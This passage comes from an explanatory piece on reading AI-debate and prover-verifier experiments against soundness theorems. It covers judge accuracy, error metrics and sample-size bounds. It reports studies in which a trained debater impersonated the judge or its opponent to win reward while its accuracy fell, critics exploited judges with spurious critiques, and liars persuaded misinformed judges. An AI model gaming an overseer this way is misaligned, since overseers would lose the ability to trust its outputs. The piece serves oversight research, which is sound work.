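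The seven million figure depends on an extremely fast oracle. Guan and colleagues computed the classifier's answers in advance, so each question was a table lookup that took about a quarter of a nanosecond. The verifier asked only 74 to 80 questions, whatever the size of the computation. If each answer took a person one minute, evaluating even the smallest computation directly would take more than four hours, while answering the verifier's questions would take about 76 minutes, so the proof would be worthwhile even at that size.

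The timings leave out the time spent saving and restoring the prover, which would matter for a large model because the verifier restores it before every query. A majority vote also doesn't need a prover, because, as Guan and colleagues point out, the verifier could have estimated the result itself by sampling about as many answers as it checked.

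## Reading experiments beside the theorems

The 2018 paper that contains Theorem 1 also reports an experiment in which Irving and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits from only six non-black pixels of each image. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection. When the pixels were chosen at random, the network named the right digit 59.4% of the time. It then judged debates between two players who could see the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, three each. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images.

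The 88.9% and the remaining 11.1% are averages over the 10,000 test images, so they are not the completeness and soundness error a reader could take them for. The 3/5 theorem bounds the error on every input. The liar won on roughly 1,100 images, and an opponent who could choose the images would choose those. The successful lies were mostly about the digits 8 and 9, such as calling a 5 an 8 or a 4 a 9. The honest player could have refuted many of them by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white, but the rules allowed only non-black pixels. A test set with more 4s and 5s would probably have given a figure below 88.9%.

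The result also depends on the players and the rules. Both players used a tree search with 10,000 simulated games per move, and the liar was credited with a win if any of the nine false digits won. This made the liar strong, but it still had to name its digit in advance. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4%, with the same judge, images and search method.

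### Four things to find in an experiment

Before comparing an experiment with a theorem, a reader can go through four steps:

1. Find out who argued for the true answer. Researchers may assign one debater to each side, or a model may defend whatever answer it prefers. In the second case, the false claims are usually mistakes, not deliberate lies.
2. Separate the results for true and false claims. The share of true claims that the judge accepts is an estimate of completeness, and the share of false claims accepted is an estimate of soundness error.
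3. Identify the strongest dishonest strategy that anyone tried. A model told once to defend a false answer is a weaker test than a model trained to get false answers accepted.
4. Check how often the judge was right without help. If the judge already knew most of the answers, high accuracy after a debate is weak evidence for debate.

Papers rarely report completeness and soundness error under those names, so the second step usually means translating.

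| Reported figure | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers accepted (false positive rate) | Soundness error, averaged over the questions and liars tested |
| Share of correct answers rejected (false negative rate) | 1 − completeness, averaged in the same way |
| Accuracy of verdicts | A mixture of the two, which depends on how many claims were true |
| Win rate of the debater assigned the true answer | The same mixture, unless the paper reports each role separately |
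| Macro-F1 or Matthews correlation | Neither one alone |
| Accuracy of the trained debater's own answers | Neither, because it measures what training produced |

Macro-F1 averages a judge's scores for identifying correct answers and for identifying wrong ones. The Matthews correlation measures how closely verdicts follow the truth. Both are useful for comparing judges, but they can be the same for two judges that accept false claims at very different rates, a difference that matters for safety. Suppose one judge accepts 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones, while another accepts 60% and 10%. On an equal mixture of true and false claims, both have an accuracy of 75%, a macro-F1 of 0.74 and a Matthews correlation of 0.52, but the first judge's soundness error (the rate at which it accepts false claims) is four times the second's.

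The MNIST results allow completeness to be separated from soundness error. If we treat the first player as Alice, who makes the claim, she wins 87.4% of the time when her digit is true and 9.6% when it is false. The first rate corresponds to completeness and the second to soundness error, both averaged over images.

Neither completeness nor soundness can be scored in experiments whose questions have no known correct answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) uses such questions and lets models choose which position to defend. This design can show whether a model argues for what it believes or for what the judge wants to hear.

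### Debates about a hidden text

Much of the early work used reading comprehension, with two debaters arguing for different answers to a question about a long text that the judge could not read in full. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results, which varied. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which one expert argues for a single answer and the judge can ask questions. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive increased the benefit.

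Debate's gain over consultancy can come from a weak baseline, because researchers often assigned the consultant a wrong answer half the time. Under that design, a judge who believes every consultant is right 50% of the time. If the consultant instead chose its own answers and got 80% of them right, the same judge would score 80%. The soundness error is 1 in both cases. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

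The studies also used different kinds of dishonest debaters. In the 2023 study they were people. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benefit in that study appeared with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues selected arguments for persuasiveness, which is a harder test of soundness than prompting alone, but their search covered only arguments the models were already likely to write.

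These experiments are a poor match for the theorems because the judge cannot read the text. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition of debate, the verifier can read the whole input but doesn't have time to work out the answer. A judge who cannot see a story may benefit simply because a debater quotes the right part of it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that debate's advantage shrank when judges could see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence.

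In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, with weak language models judging stronger ones. When the debaters had no information that the judges lacked, the judges did not consistently do better with a debate than when answering alone.

### People as judges

Two newer studies used human judges who already held beliefs about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. They were right 70.1% of the time after debates and 60.0% after consultancy. Language models that imitated people with similar backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% after debates.

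Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, one assigned a true statement and the other a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between the statements before and after the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

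Accuracy started low partly by design, since about half of the judges in each group began with a false general belief about the topic. The change in accuracy therefore measures how well debate corrects a group with many mistaken members. The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, 53 of whom ended up right, so the margin of error is about ten points either way.

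The debater with the false statement convinced about 42% of these judges. It had no training in deceiving them and did not know what they believed beforehand, so a trained liar might convince more. A better honest debater might reduce the figure, so 42% is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the soundness error in a theorem's sense. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%. Letting groups discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

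### Language models as judges

The same debates gave mixed results when language models judged them. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 85.3% of the time without debate and 79.0% of the time after reading the debates, a drop that was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, even though it had more room to improve than the other two judges, which already answered most questions correctly without debate.

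Carro and colleagues also instructed judges to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy then barely changed, from 52.3% to 50.8%, but this average combines two very different groups. Judges with true beliefs improved from 91.4% to 93.4%, while judges with false beliefs fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, so the debater with the false statement won about 92% of the debates in front of the second group.

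Elasky and colleagues used a design that comes closer to overseeing a model's actual work. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic decides whether to agree with the solution or dispute it, so neither has to defend an assigned answer. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decides whether the solution is correct. The experiments tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems or 120 abstract visual puzzles.

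Debate improved the judge's macro-F1 over consultancy for three pairs and had no clear effect for the other two. For those three, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often than under consultancy and rejected correct ones about as often. Average soundness error therefore fell, while completeness hardly changed. The judges had room to improve, especially on the puzzles, of which Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% unaided and Opus 4.5 only 28.8%.

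However, these wrong solutions were ordinary mistakes by the proposer. Neither model was told to deceive, so the lower error rate is evidence about catching mistakes rather than deliberate deception. The judges' accuracy came to match the critic's closely, which is good if the critic is honest. The experiments did not include a critic that tried to get wrong solutions accepted.

The two failures help explain when debate succeeds. In both pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge did less checking when a critic was present. As judge, gpt-oss-20B showed signs of independent checking in 67% to 82% of its correct consultancy verdicts but only 16% to 31% of its correct debate verdicts, where it tended to summarise the critic's view instead. Debate theorems assume that the verifier always carries out the check the protocol prescribes, so they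 don't cover a judge that skips it.

Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals made almost no difference. On the pairs that benefited, the judge reached the same verdict from the opening statements alone as from the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. This supports asking for one independent critique, but it provides little evidence about the long exchanges that let debate reach PSPACE.

An adversarial format isn't always best. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together before a judge decided. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse than debate for stronger ones. The soundness theorems for debate don't apply to the collaborative format, because they require an opponent who disputes false claims even when the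 other side wants to settle.

### Training the debaters

All of these experiments used models without further training. Training models to win debates pushes them much harder to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. In one version, Alice wrote a solution and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged it. In the other, Bob wrote a critique of the solution before the judge decided. One model learned both roles, and the judge stayed fixed throughout training.

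Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. She began to include remarks in her solutions in which she impersonated the judge or the opponent. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth held roughly steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy did not collapse.

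Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap. These figures measure the quality of Alice's solutions, not how often the judge accepted a false one. The correlation is closer to what the theorems describe, but it combines two kinds of error, accepting false solutions and rejecting correct ones.

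Bob could also fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem. His wins against Alice's correct solutions were failures of completeness. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but made subtle errors harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless something restricts the players. They also describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the proposer's accuracy increased even though the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. A rise in the proposer's accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that verdicts are improving.

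### Models trained as provers and verifiers

Another line of research trains a model to produce proofs, a model to check them, or both. These papers borrow the terms completeness and soundness, but depending on the paper, soundness may rest on a theorem about the verifier, a training objective that rewards rejecting false proofs, or only test results.

Amit and colleagues' self-proving models have the strongest basis, because their soundness doesn't depend on training. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) explains that the verifier is fixed and written by hand. If training goes wrong, the model fails to prove true claims, but the verifier is no more likely to accept false ones.

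The theory behind prover-verifier games (Anil and colleagues, 2022) and neural interactive proofs (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) concerns when an equilibrium of the training game corresponds to a valid proof system. Soundness then depends on training having reached that equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained provers in a related game and found that people with little time could check the resulting solutions more easily. This experiment measured legibility, and a solution that is easy to follow can still be wrong.

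A newer example is *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). One model turns a solver's answer into a checkable proof, while a "sneaky" model receives the true answer and writes a convincing proof of a false answer. The verifier learns to tell the two kinds of proof apart. The paper proves that completeness, soundness and faithfulness to the solver hold exactly when the three models are at equilibrium. Training is meant to reach that equilibrium but may not, so the theorem doesn't establish soundness for any particular trained verifier.

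*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies what a verifier can learn from examples when problems are drawn at random from a distribution. It also warns that "soundness" and "completeness" have a third meaning in formal logic. There, soundness means that everything provable is true, and completeness means that everything true is provable. Neither definition involves probability or a dishonest prover.

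*Trust but Verify* (2026) is at the other end. In it, one unmodified language model questions another and then accepts or rejects its answer. The paper claims no formal soundness and instead tests whether accepted answers are more accurate than rejected ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the difference collapsed because the verifier lacked the subject knowledge to judge the answers.

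| Approach | Basis for soundness | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-proving models | Proved for a fixed verifier and every prover | A mistake in the verifier or its proof |
| Prover-verifier games and neural interactive proofs | Proved at certain equilibria, trained for in practice | Training that stops elsewhere |
| Decoupled prover-verifier games | Proved at equilibrium, trained for in practice | A liar stronger than the sneaky model in training |
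| Verifiers learned from examples | Studied for problems from a fixed distribution | Problems from another distribution |
| *Trust but Verify* | Only measured | New questions, models or ways of lying |

### What 300 trials can establish

Suppose a developer tests a judge on 300 false claims and it rejects them all. If its true rate of accepting false claims were 1%, the chance of it rejecting all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. If a judge accepts none of n false claims, the 95% upper bound on its acceptance rate is about 3/n. A single acceptance among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

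Only false claims count towards n. If half of the 300 claims were true, the bound on soundness error would be 2%. Repeated runs on the same claim may add nothing, so 30 claims judged ten times each could count as only 30 trials, with a bound of about 9.5%.

As error rates shrink, confirming them by sampling soon becomes impractical. Confirming a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and confirming 2⁻⁴⁰, the target in Guan and colleagues' proof system, would take more than three trillion. Their verifier needs about 76 questions because a proof provides the rest of the evidence.

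More trials also don't help against dishonest models that weren't in the test. Suppose a certain phrase always fools the judge, and an ordinary model uses it in one argument out of 100,000. The chance that it appears in 300 trials is 0.3%. A model rewarded for each falsehood the judge accepts could learn to use the phrase every time, which would raise the soundness error to 1. The impersonation in Kenton and colleagues' baseline spread in much this way. Training had to discover it, and it ended up in nearly every solution.

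Without a proof, the next best option is to search for stronger dishonest debaters. In a 2026 forum post, *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, the research group Arcadia Alignment did this without training. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and in some debates 20 rebuttals to each critique. The group then calculated the outcome if each player chose the option that did best with the judge. With rebuttals, each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500.

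When there was no critic, selecting the solutions to programming problems that the judge rated highest raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. This selection favored wrong programs that convinced the judge. Adding a critic largely removed the effect. Selecting the strongest critiques instead of using ordinary ones made no reliable difference, though the estimates were too noisy to detect a small difference.

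Such a search can prove that a judge is vulnerable, but not that it is safe. Fifty samples have only about a 5% chance of including a trick that the model uses once in 1,000 attempts. Training can find rarer tricks by gradually making them more likely, but a future model may use tricks that today's models never produce. A reader should therefore ask how hard the researchers searched, and give more weight to the highest success rate any liar achieved than to the average.

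### What experiments can test and proofs cannot

A soundness theorem covers every liar only if its assumptions about honest debaters, judges and training hold. Experiments are the only evidence available on whether those assumptions hold, so theorems are not simply better evidence than experiments.

The debate theorems assume that a debater with the truth on its side can win. Kenton and colleagues tested something close to this by rewarding Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether Alice was right or wrong. Bob learned slowly. When they instead rewarded him for classifying solutions himself, he became accurate, so his main difficulty was persuading the judge rather than finding the answer. This difficulty doesn't arise in the theorems, where the honest debater has a winning strategy as long as the verifier follows its instructions.

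They also played Alice against Bob using versions from different stages of training, to look for signs that training had settled. Both improved early on, but neither improved consistently after about 40% of training, and there was no clear cycling. This is evidence for the local equilibrium that Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch requires, but not for a global one.

Experiments can also supply numbers to put into a theorem. Zhang and colleagues study a person who checks an AI model's claim through a series of small tests and may make mistakes. Their soundness theorem holds whatever strategy the model uses, as long as someone can bound how often one test passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a test wrongly. One of their examples is a randomised test of matrix multiplication, which a wrong product passes at most half the time, whoever produced it.

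If the person makes no mistakes, seven such tests reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to 1/128, or 0.8%. Suppose an experiment shows that the person makes a mistake on 1% of the tests. Even if every mistake favors the wrong verdict, a wrong product passes all seven at most 0.9% of the time (0.51⁷), and a correct one passes at least 93% of the time (0.99⁷). With mistakes on 5% of the tests, the bounds become 1.5% and 70%.

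The slip rate is now the weak point. The test's randomness limits what any liar can do, but the experiment measured slips only on the material that people saw. If a model could make mistakes more likely by how it presented its numbers, the 1% would no longer apply. The theorem holds only if mistakes stay below a limit after every possible dialogue, so the developer still has to search for the presentations that confuse people most.
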